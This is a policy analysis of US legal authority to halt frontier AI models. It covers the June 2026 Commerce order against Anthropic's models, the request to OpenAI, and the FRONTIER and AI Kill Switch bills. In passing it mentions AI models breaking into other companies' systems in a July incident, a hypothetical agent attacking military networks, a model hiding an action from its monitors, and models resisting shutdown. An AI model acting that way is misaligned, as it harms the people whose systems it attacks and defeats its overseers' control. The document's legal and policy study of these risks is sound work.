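The Defense Production Act, a Korean War law, applies to purely domestic business. It lets the government demand information from companies, and President Biden's 2023 order relied on it to make AI developers report their training runs. The government can also make companies put its contracts first and allocate materials, services and facilities for national defence. In theory, officials could use these powers to steer chips away from a developer that ignored safety requirements, or order it to work on something else. Bullock and colleagues thought this would be unprecedentedly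 aggressive. No president had used the allocation power since the Cold War ended. The Act is meant to get companies to produce things, and it doesn't expressly let the government switch off a product because it is dangerous. Congress also has to keep renewing it, and the 2019 renewal ran only to September 2025.

President Trump used the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 for his tariffs until the Supreme Court stopped him. The act lets a president who has declared an emergency block transactions involving a foreign country or citizen. The threat must come at least substantially from abroad, so a danger arising in a Californian data centre and affecting only Americans would not qualify. The act also exempts "informational materials", and Bullock and colleagues considered it unsettled whether this exemption covers model weights.

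The Communications Act of 1934 might come closest to a domestic shutdown power. In a national emergency, it lets the president close or seize certain electronic devices, which might include servers. Bullock and colleagues thought a president was unlikely to use it for AI.

### The order to Anthropic

Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary testing scheme. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would decide which models were good enough at hacking to count as "covered frontier models". Developers could then let the government examine those models for up to 30 days before giving them to other trusted partners. The order does not authorise a compulsory licence, but it does not change agencies' existing powers either.

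Ten days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used one of those powers. On 9 June Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of cybersecurity partners. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Lutnick's letter arrived on 12 June and required a licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could use either model inside or outside the United States.

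The government had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards, but Lutnick gave a somewhat different reason in the letter. He wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might obtain the models, according to Reuters, which saw a copy (*US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, 2026). He threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if Anthropic didn't comply.

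*Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, identifies two legal grounds in the letter. The first is a power in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to put interim controls on emerging technologies. An expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power. The second is a rule on exports that might reach foreign military intelligence.

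Both are open to challenge. Anthropic's customers use the model over the internet and don't receive a copy, and in 2009, 2011 and 2014 the department had advised companies that this kind of access to software is not an export. Congress was considering a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that the department didn't already have that power. The military-intelligence rule concerns particular countries, but Lutnick applied it to every foreigner in the world.

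On 18 June, in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), four members of the House asked Lutnick whether he had followed the consultation and public notice steps that the 2018 law requires before the department controls an emerging technology. They also asked what evidence he had, whether other models could do the same things, what would end the restriction, and who would decide. Two of the four, Jay Obernolte and Ted Lieu, each introduced a bill five weeks later that would let the federal government halt frontier AI models.

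The order ended before any court ruled on it. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada had sued to overturn it, but the government was already negotiating with Anthropic. On 26 June Lutnick let listed trusted partners use Mythos 5 again, while reserving the right to change the terms, according to the Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block*. On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models, 18 days after imposing them, and Anthropic restored access the next day.

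In return, or at least at the same time, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also refuses more harmless coding requests. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic also promises the government earlier access to new models and their safeguards, quick warnings about serious ways to bypass those safeguards, and computing power for official testing. Fortune (2026) reported that Lutnick described the two weeks of work as ensuring that Fable had "alignment" with American interests, which could mean much more than fixing one weakness.

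### The request to OpenAI

Two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science policy, asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 to partners the government approved. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. No order to OpenAI has been made public.

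OpenAI began a limited preview on 26 June. About 20 partners had access at first, according to Quartz (2026), and Sam Altman told staff that the government was approving access "customer by customer". OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) called this a short-term step and said it should not become the normal procedure, because it kept the best tools from people who needed them, including those defending computer networks.

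The Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISI, ran more tests, and OpenAI kept technical staff in Washington to answer questions. The company then announced a general release for 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the administration had given it a "green light". A White House official disputed this, saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when to release their models.

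The official was probably right about the law. The executive order created no licence, and nobody has identified another law that required OpenAI to wait. But OpenAI had a strong reason to agree to a request, because two weeks earlier it had seen its main competitor lose its best products in an evening.

### Two conclusions from the same month

An opponent of new legislation can argue that the government already has what it needs. It stopped one company's models within hours and delayed another's without using any legal power. CAISI tested the models, Anthropic improved a safeguard, and the public had access again in under three weeks. A statute with hearings and deadlines might only have slowed officials down.

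But Lutnick's order worked as a shutdown only because Anthropic couldn't tell foreigners from Americans. If it could have, Fable 5 would have stayed available to every American citizen, including any who wanted to misuse it. Developers now have a good commercial reason to build nationality checks, so a similar order might not shut down the next model at all. It also wouldn't keep a dangerous model from the company's own American staff. The voluntary approach fails if a company refuses to cooperate.

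The order may also have been a mistake. When Anthropic tested the reported technique on other models, several weaker ones found the same software flaws. Every model it tried, including the small and cheap Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the report's one piece of attack code. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but Lutnick's letter had given no technical details to compare it with. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts publicly supported the company's position.

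Anthropic itself wants the government to be able to block unsafe models, through a legal process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) warns that without broader rules, the Commerce Department may have only private, one-off orders to use. The events of June support a bounded law more than they support leaving things alone, because the existing powers are too narrow for a danger inside the United States and gave Anthropic little protection against an error.

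Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act requires written reasons and stated conditions for ending an order, which would address most of the House members' questions. The section would also have been hard to use against Fable 5, because Lutnick would have needed to find a risk of catastrophe. A technique that exposed minor flaws would probably not have met that standard.

The bill is less clear about whether a company can defend itself by showing that a competitor's model gives the same help. The U.S. House text counts a model's help with a cyber weapon only if that help "is not publicly available", so Anthropic could have replied that anyone could get the same help from GPT-5.5. But another clause excuses information only when people can find it somewhere other than a foundation model, the bill's term for a general-purpose AI model. The Secretary could use that clause to reject the defense. That reading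 makes some sense, since otherwise two companies with equally dangerous models could each avoid a halt by citing the other's, but Congress should settle the question in the bill's text.

### One route for every official

The FRONTIER Act would also stop officials from improvising as they did in June. Under its exclusivity clause, they and the President could use only section 8 to limit a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, unless another law authorised the step and expressly mentioned section 8. The President could not use the Defense Production Act or the 1977 emergency law for this purpose.

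The clause might not have blocked the June order, because Lutnick cited foreign military intelligence rather than a catastrophe. It would have done even less for OpenAI, because although a developer can sue over a breach of the clause, a company that has agreed to a request probably doesn't want to sue.

The clause could hinder the agencies that defend the country. It covers any action with the "purpose or effect" of limiting a developer's deployment or internal use of a model. Suppose an AI agent running on its developer's servers starts breaking into military networks, and the Pentagon wants to disable those servers because a catastrophe is imminent. The clause seems to require an order from the Commerce Secretary. The same problem could arise if CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, told civilian departments to immediately stop using a model. The text has no exception for the government's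 own computers, though a judge might well decide that the government can choose what runs on them.

A willing Secretary could solve the problem quickly with a provisional order. The danger is that the Secretary might disagree or be unreachable. The Pentagon would have more freedom to act against a stolen copy running abroad, since the developer would no longer be the one using the model.

Congress can probably bind the President in this way most of the time. In 1952 the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing steel mills during the Korean War, partly because Congress had earlier considered and rejected giving the government that power. A president who defied an express ban would have a weaker case than Truman did. During an actual attack, though, a president would almost certainly claim a constitutional power to defend the country, and a court might agree. Congress would do better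 to write exceptions for attacks in progress and for the government's own networks than to leave officials to decide in an emergency whether to obey the statute.

### If both July bills passed

The AI Kill Switch Act doesn't mention section 8. If Congress passed both bills unamended, the exclusivity clause would therefore prevent the Secretary of Homeland Security from ordering a shutdown based on an imminent catastrophic risk.

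Homeland Security could reply that its orders rest instead on an incident having already occurred. That argument would work well for a minor incident, such as a model hiding an action from its monitors without endangering anyone. But after a serious incident, the main reason to shut a model down is usually to prevent something worse, and the company could sue in the federal district court in Washington, arguing that only the Commerce Secretary may act for that reason. Homeland Security's authority would therefore be clearest over the least dangerous incidents, which can't be what the sponsors of either bill want.

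The order in which the President signed the bills might matter, because courts often prefer the later of two conflicting laws. But judges first try to give effect to both, and a company could use the uncertainty to litigate for several weeks.

Even without a lawsuit, the two systems would overlap awkwardly. A developer whose model escaped its control would have to report to both departments, on different deadlines. It could receive two orders about the same model with different conditions, and would have to challenge them in different courts. Homeland Security must consult the Commerce Secretary before issuing an order, but the FRONTIER Act doesn't require Commerce to consult Homeland Security.

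The bills would also complement each other. A company could carry out an order from Commerce much more easily if it already had a working shutdown system, which only the AI Kill Switch Act requires. Homeland Security could subpoena evidence that Commerce has no power to demand, and share it with Commerce. Congress could keep these benefits by adding a sentence to the AI Kill Switch Act that refers to section 8 and specifies which department leads when both have grounds to act.

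### Which department

The proposals would give the decision to very different officials:

| Holder | Proposals | Relevant expertise | Competing duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| President | CAIP's 2024 draft, in an emergency | Little of its own, but access to every agency | Politics, diplomacy and the economy |
| Commerce Department | S. 5616; FRONTIER Act | CAISI's testers; export control staff | Promoting American business |
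| Homeland Security | AI Kill Switch Act | CISA's knowledge of cyberattacks and infrastructure | Keeping the voluntary cooperation of companies it advises |
| Energy Department | S. 2938, for testing only | National laboratories; nuclear secrets | Building and using AI for its own research |
| New agency or department | 2023 framework; CAIP's drafts; Sanders–Casar bill | None until it hires | None at first |

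Any cabinet secretary can sign a letter in an afternoon, as Lutnick did. Working out whether a danger is real takes longer, and a department whose staff already know the models can do it faster. Commerce's CAISI tested both companies' models in June and July, so Commerce has the best practical claim to an emergency power today. A new agency would need years to catch up, so it would suit a permanent licensing system better than an emergency next month.

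Commerce's conflicting missions are a weakness. A Secretary whose job includes promoting American technology exports may hesitate to halt the best-selling AI model. The Atomic Energy Commission had a similar conflict because it both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety. In 1974 Congress abolished it and gave the safety work to a separate commission. The Energy Department, which later took over much of the remaining work, has a similar conflict over AI because it works with AI companies on its own scientific projects.

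Homeland Security has no comparable duty to promote the industry, and CISA, which is part of the department, already issues binding cybersecurity instructions to civilian agencies. The department would be a sensible choice for halting a model that was attacking computer networks, but it is less obviously suited to judging whether a model's advice on pathogens is dangerous. CISA also lost about a third of its staff in 2025.

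Trump's June order gave the technical judgment to the NSA instead, and gave Commerce only a consulting role. The NSA probably knows more about hacking than any other agency. But it also hacks foreign governments, so it may want to use a model's dangerous ability as well as contain it, and its secrecy would make its decisions hard to check. None of the bills would let it halt a model. Commerce could issue halt orders but be required to get a technical opinion from the NSA, CISA or the national laboratories, depending on the danger. This would draw on the expertise of each without letting several departments halt the same model.

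### Independence after *Trump v. Slaughter*

Congress usually protected such decisions from politics by giving them to a commission whose members the president could dismiss only for a good reason, such as neglect of duty. On 29 June 2026, the day before Lutnick withdrew the Anthropic order, the Supreme Court largely ended that option by ruling 6–3 in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the president may remove members of the Federal Trade Commission at will. The decision overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 case that independent commissions had relied on.

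The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that the president can probably now remove members of dozens of similar bodies without cause. The reasoning applies to any agency that makes binding rules for private parties, decides cases against them or sues them for the government. A body that licensed or halted AI models would do at least one of these. In *Trump v. Cook*, decided the same day, the Court kept for-cause protection for governors of the Federal Reserve, but it relied on the Federal Reserve's distinct history, which a new AI regulator would not share.

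The ruling undercuts the 2023 Blumenthal–Hawley framework most, because the framework called for an independent oversight body. Congress could still create one, but a president could dismiss its leaders for refusing to license a friendly company or halt a hostile one. The ruling changes little for Commerce, Homeland Security or Energy, because presidents could already dismiss their secretaries. A new agency would still have the advantage of a single mission, but it would not be much more independent than a department.

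The ruling also weakens the case for an attractive fix to the emergency bills, a separate appeal board like the one for FAA emergency orders. New people would review the case, but the president who wanted the halt could probably dismiss them too. The Court left open how far Congress can protect lower-ranking officials, so a hearing officer might be harder to dismiss than a board member. Federal judges, who have life tenure, are the only decision-makers in these designs whom a president certainly can't dismiss.

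Congress can still slow a president down through procedure. The Congressional Research Service suggests requiring Senate confirmation, a quorum, or a supermajority vote, which on a bipartisan board would need at least one vote from the minority party. An AI law could let one official halt a model for a few weeks, then require a supermajority of a board to approve any extension. That would make it harder to keep a halt in place for political reasons. But an order against a dangerous model would also lapse if the Senate left too many seats empty, or the president fired too many members, for the board to vote on extending it.

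## What happened to the proposals in Congress

No federal official holds any of these powers yet. By early December 2026, Congress had passed none of the proposals, and no committee appears to have voted on one. Every bill introduced in the 119th Congress will lapse when that Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

| Proposal | Sponsors | How far it got |
|---|---|---|
| Blumenthal–Hawley framework (2023) | Blumenthal, Hawley | Hearings in 2023, but no licensing bill |
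| Romney group's framework and S. 5616 (2024) | Romney, Reed, Moran, King; Hassan joined for the bill | Lapsed in January 2025 |
| Center for AI Policy's act (2024 and 2025) | None | Never introduced |
| AI Risk Evaluation Act, S. 2938 | Hawley; Blumenthal and Blackburn as cosponsors | Senate Commerce Committee |
| FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925 | Obernolte; five cosponsors | House Energy and Commerce Committee; House Science Committee |
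| AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917 | Lieu, with Nathaniel Moran | House Homeland Security Committee |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, S. 5493 | Sanders; Casar in the House | Unveiled in September 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Trahan | Summary published on 19 November |
| SAFE AI Act | Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer | Outline on 19 November, then a discussion draft |
| MONITOR Act | Schiff | Public by 4 December |

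### Stuck in committee

S. 2938 has been pending the longest. LegisLetter's *S. 2938* (2025) lists the bill's latest action as referral to the Senate Commerce Committee on 29 September 2025, the day Hawley introduced it. A year later, Hawley and Blumenthal were still asking Senate leaders for a vote.

The FRONTIER Act started with broader support. The U.S. House of Representatives record lists Democrats Lori Trahan, Scott Peters and Suhas Subramanyam and Republicans Erin Houchin and Scott Franklin as cosponsors, so with Obernolte the bill had three supporters from each party. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows no action on the bill after its referral on 23 July. Subramanyam wanted a committee vote in September but apparently didn't get one, since Broadband Breakfast was still discussing the bill "as introduced" in late November.

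On 18 November, the committee that holds the AI Kill Switch Act questioned Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin, who would issue shutdown orders under the bill, and Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, whom Mullin would have to consult. But the hearing was about a series of technology outages. Giella (2026), in *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*, reports that Clayton had ruled out a cyberattack as the cause.

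In September the Senate blocked John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act, which would have required developers to include a way for people to shut their systems down. On 10 September, Gold reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (2026) that senators from both parties might introduce a separate safety bill as early as the following week. The Senate was still working on a framework on 16 September, when Americans for Responsible Innovation and its allies wrote to Senate leaders. The same day, members of both parties urged House leaders to act immediately, according to *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026).

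Other AI bills advanced in committee. On 25 June, the House Science Committee approved Obernolte's bill to write CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) found that none of the 11 had reached the House floor by mid-September. A bill that funds a testing office is easier to approve than one that lets officials act on the results, because it doesn't threaten any company's product.

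### What could still pass, and what starts again

Lieu wants Congress to pass his bill in the lame-duck session, the weeks between an election and the new Congress. He told Bloomberg Government on 9 November that the bill was a "common sense idea" that could pass in that time. The House can skip the committee stage if two-thirds of members voting agree. The Senate can move as quickly only if no senator objects, and Kennedy's experience in September suggests this may be difficult.

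The President could also stop a late bill without a formal veto. He has ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign or return a bill. If a bill reached him after about 22 December, the Congress would end before the ten days ran out, and the bill would die unless he signed it.

Sponsors who reintroduce their bills after 3 January will have to collect cosponsors again. This does not affect Trahan's revision or the SAFE AI Act, which are not yet bills. Romney, an earlier sponsor, did not seek re-election in 2024 and left the Senate when his bill lapsed.

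Lieu's position has improved because his party won both chambers in the midterm elections and House Democrats elected him caucus chair, their fourth-highest post, on 18 November. Broadband Breakfast reports that he is drafting a separate bill on testing, auditing and disclosure. Casar is considering his narrower "skinny bill", and the SAFE AI sponsors are still taking comments on their bill.

But Democrats will control Congress, not the White House. Before the election, Trump promised to become "Mr. Veto" if Republicans lost their majority, Giella reports. Overriding a veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if every member votes, so a halt power would almost certainly need Republican support. Londono (2026), of the libertarian Cato Institute, argues in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* that the veto favours light rules. It might also favour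 a narrow emergency bill over a licensing system, although Trump could veto either.

### The change of administration

After Trump took office in January 2025, the White House was no longer sympathetic to the senators' licensing plans. He revoked Biden's 2023 order on AI that month, and in February Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that the AI future would not "be won by hand-wringing about safety". The Center for AI Policy rewrote its act to appeal to Republicans, then ran out of money.

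The change of administration only partly explains what happened to the proposals. Blumenthal and Hawley released their framework sixteen months before Biden left office but did not introduce a licensing bill in that time. Romney's group introduced S. 5616 two weeks before the 118th Congress ended, too late for it to pass under any president. Hawley, a Republican, introduced his testing bill while Trump was in office.

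### The preemption bargain

For much of 2025 Congress argued about whether to stop states from regulating AI. In July the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws from a budget bill. Marsha Blackburn, who later cosponsored S. 2938, led the amendment. *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025) reported another Republican attempt in November. Supporters hoped to put it in the annual defence authorisation act, which often carries unrelated measures, but the act passed without it.

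Trump then signed an order in December 2025 under which states could lose federal funds over their AI laws. Democrats responded with the GUARDRAILS Act, which would block the order. Maui Now lists Lieu, Beyer and Jacobs among the bill's House sponsors, and all three have since sponsored proposals to let the federal government halt frontier AI models. They were unlikely to accept weaker state laws in exchange for that federal power.

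Obernolte offered roughly that exchange, with companies accepting binding federal duties in return for one set of rules on catastrophic risk instead of fifty. According to LawAI, a legal research group, he spent months looking for a Democratic partner before he persuaded Trahan. She wrote that Anthropic's announcement of Mythos and its hacking abilities had motivated her.

Their June draft would have preempted state laws on AI development for three years. House Democrats rejected it within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Public Citizen, a consumer group, called it "disastrous". The Tech Oversight Project, which campaigned against the draft, released polls in which 56% of Obernolte's constituents and 63% of Trahan's opposed weakening their states' AI laws, according to Gizmodo's *New Bipartisan Legislation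 Takes a Big Step Forward in Restricting State Regulation*. The exact figures deserve some caution because they come from an opponent of the draft. The sponsors did narrow the preemption clause.

The FRONTIER Act would bar states from placing "new substantive obligations" on developers covering risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. States could still enforce general laws, protect children and regulate how people use AI, but the bill would prevent a state such as Illinois from requiring tougher audits than the federal ones. Lieu told Bloomberg Government that he would reject a bill that barred states from exceeding federal standards.

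On 19 November Trahan changed sides on this point. Under her revised summary, the federal rules would preempt weaker state laws but leave in place those that protect people better. The SAFE AI Act would also set a federal minimum that states could exceed. The dispute doesn't split perfectly along party lines. Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, welcomed the room the act left for Utah to set its own safeguards (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

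Making the federal rules a floor that states can exceed makes the bill easier for Democrats to support, but it removes much of what companies would gain, because developers would still have to check every state for stricter rules. The White House has said that its own AI framework can succeed only if it applies "uniformly across the United States". The FRONTIER Act's emergency power has been much less contentious than the clause on state laws, but it can't pass unless the sponsors resolve the dispute over the clause or move the power to another bill.

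Both sides of this dispute have also funded political groups. In 2025 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and others backed Leading the Future, a political fund that started with more than $100 million and favours a single national standard. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want stronger safeguards. Nobody has shown that either group's spending stopped a particular halt bill.

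### Several committees, one subject

The department a bill would empower tends to determine which committee receives it. According to Yona's *Bipartisan Bill Seeks ‘Kill Switch’ for Frontier AI Models After Cyber Incident*, the AI Kill Switch Act would amend the Homeland Security Act of 2002. That helps explain why the Homeland Security Committee has the bill. The FRONTIER Act would give power to the Commerce Secretary and went to two other committees. A bill that combined the two would probably need the agreement of all three chairs, and the conflict between the bills would be hard to resolve in any one committee.

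S. 2938 would place its testing programme in the Energy Department, but the bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee. The committee's chairman, Ted Cruz, had led the Senate effort to block state AI laws and had little reason to schedule a vote on strict federal testing. Democrats will choose the committee chairs in January, which removes that obstacle but doesn't reduce the number of committees involved.

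### What the events of 2026 changed

Five of the ten proposals in the table appeared between the Mythos announcement in April 2026 and the end of November. Trahan has linked her support for the June draft to Mythos. Lieu wrote that the June order against Anthropic proved the need for his bill, because officials had to "improvise with a blunt trade instrument" that had no risk thresholds or intermediate options.

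Lieu and Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI admitted responsibility for the July break-in at Hugging Face. They had already written the bill when the break-in was first publicly reported, so the break-in is a weaker explanation for the bill than the timing suggests, though it gave them a better argument for it. It had more influence on Subramanyam, who asked for containment rules because of it.

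Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI told Giella that 81% of voters in his group's pre-election poll wanted candidates who support AI safety. This public concern doesn't settle which bill should pass, because a voter could want such candidates and still oppose every bill in the table.

### Who supports what

The AI Kill Switch Act has the clearest backing from safety groups. MacKenzie reports that Americans for Responsible Innovation endorsed it, and the Alliance for Secure AI, ControlAI and the AI Policy Network also support it. Bill Gates, Microsoft's co-founder, thinks the discussion is premature because models can't yet seize computers and resist shutdown. He would rather require monitoring. The Hugging Face incident partly supports him, because OpenAI could still deactivate the prototype even though the models had broken into other companies' systems.

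Opinion on July's FRONTIER Act depends on how much people trust companies to write their own safety rules. The Foundation for American Innovation attacked the compulsory testing in Blackburn's draft but was much friendlier to this bill in *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*, published in its newsletter, Policy Gradients. The September coalition led by Americans for Responsible Innovation, with members ranging from Consumer Reports to the Institute for Family Studies, wants the government to set mandatory standards itself. The FRONTIER Act falls short of this because developers would write their own frameworks, although the government would set their minimum contents.

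S. 2938 has support from Americans for Responsible Innovation and MIRI. The Sanders–Casar ban has fewer supporters among established groups. Roll Call reported that some AI company employees endorsed it, but the Alliance for Secure AI did not.

Trump has stated his position mostly in general terms. His September speech to the United Nations is hard to reconcile with the Sanders–Casar pause. His administration has been willing to restrict particular models through export controls and private requests, so it may object less to halting a model than to a law that limits how it can halt one.

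The developers have supported parts of these ideas. Anthropic wants the government to have a fair legal process for blocking unsafe models. This is close to the aim of the FRONTIER Act's emergency power, but it is not an endorsement of the bill. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised independent evaluators "employee-like access", though he could withdraw that promise. The bill would legally require the largest companies to provide similar access.

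### How provisions passed between the texts

Some provisions have a documented origin. Others only resemble earlier ones, and drafters facing the same problem may simply have reached the same answer.

| Provision | Earlier text | Later text | Evidence of a link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line at 10^26 operations | Biden's 2023 order | Most later bills | CSIS traces it to the order |
| Compulsory Energy Department testing | S. 2938 | Blackburn's draft | Near-identical text; Blackburn then cosponsored S. 2938 |
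| Audits and incident reports | State laws in California, New York and Illinois | June 2026 draft | Lawyers' comparison of the texts |
| Tiers, audits and private assessors | June 2026 draft | FRONTIER Act | The sponsors confirm it |
| Emergency orders | Center for AI Policy's act | FRONTIER Act | Likeness only |
| Review office in the Commerce Department | S. 5616 | Trahan's revision | Likeness only |
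| Licence to release | Frameworks of 2023 and 2024 | MONITOR Act | Likeness only |

The link between the June draft and the FRONTIER Act is the best documented. The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act* describes the bill as part of the same framework, and all four members whom Gizmodo named as ready to sign on to the draft became cosponsors of the bill. The sponsors proposed to limit the states' powers, but DLA Piper found that the draft borrowed heavily from the three state laws. Of these, only Illinois's required outside audits, making it the closest parallel to the draft's private assessors.

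No similar public record shows where the emergency power came from. The draft that Obernolte and Trahan released on 4 June did not include it, but the bill of 23 July did. Between those dates, Obernolte signed a letter questioning the Commerce Department's order to Anthropic, so that episode probably influenced him. The Center for AI Policy's act had linked emergency orders to catastrophic risk two years earlier, but no public evidence connects the two texts.

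In August, *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* criticised the bill for giving a large job to an office that it hardly set up. Trahan's revision three months later included a new regulator. She may have acted on that criticism, but other people could easily have told her the same thing. S. 2938 and the first Sanders–Casar summary share wording that is slightly stronger evidence of influence. Both cover a system that people could "easily" modify to reach superintelligence, so the Sanders–Casar drafters may well have read the earlier bill.

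The FRONTIER Act omitted the June draft's whistleblower protection and CAISI funding. Neither July bill kept the power to seize weights, the permits for training or the compensation for innocent parties that the Center for AI Policy had proposed. The emergency bills also seem to omit the Romney group's requirement that cloud companies report heavy users of computing power, although those reports could help officials find a large training run that its developer had not disclosed.
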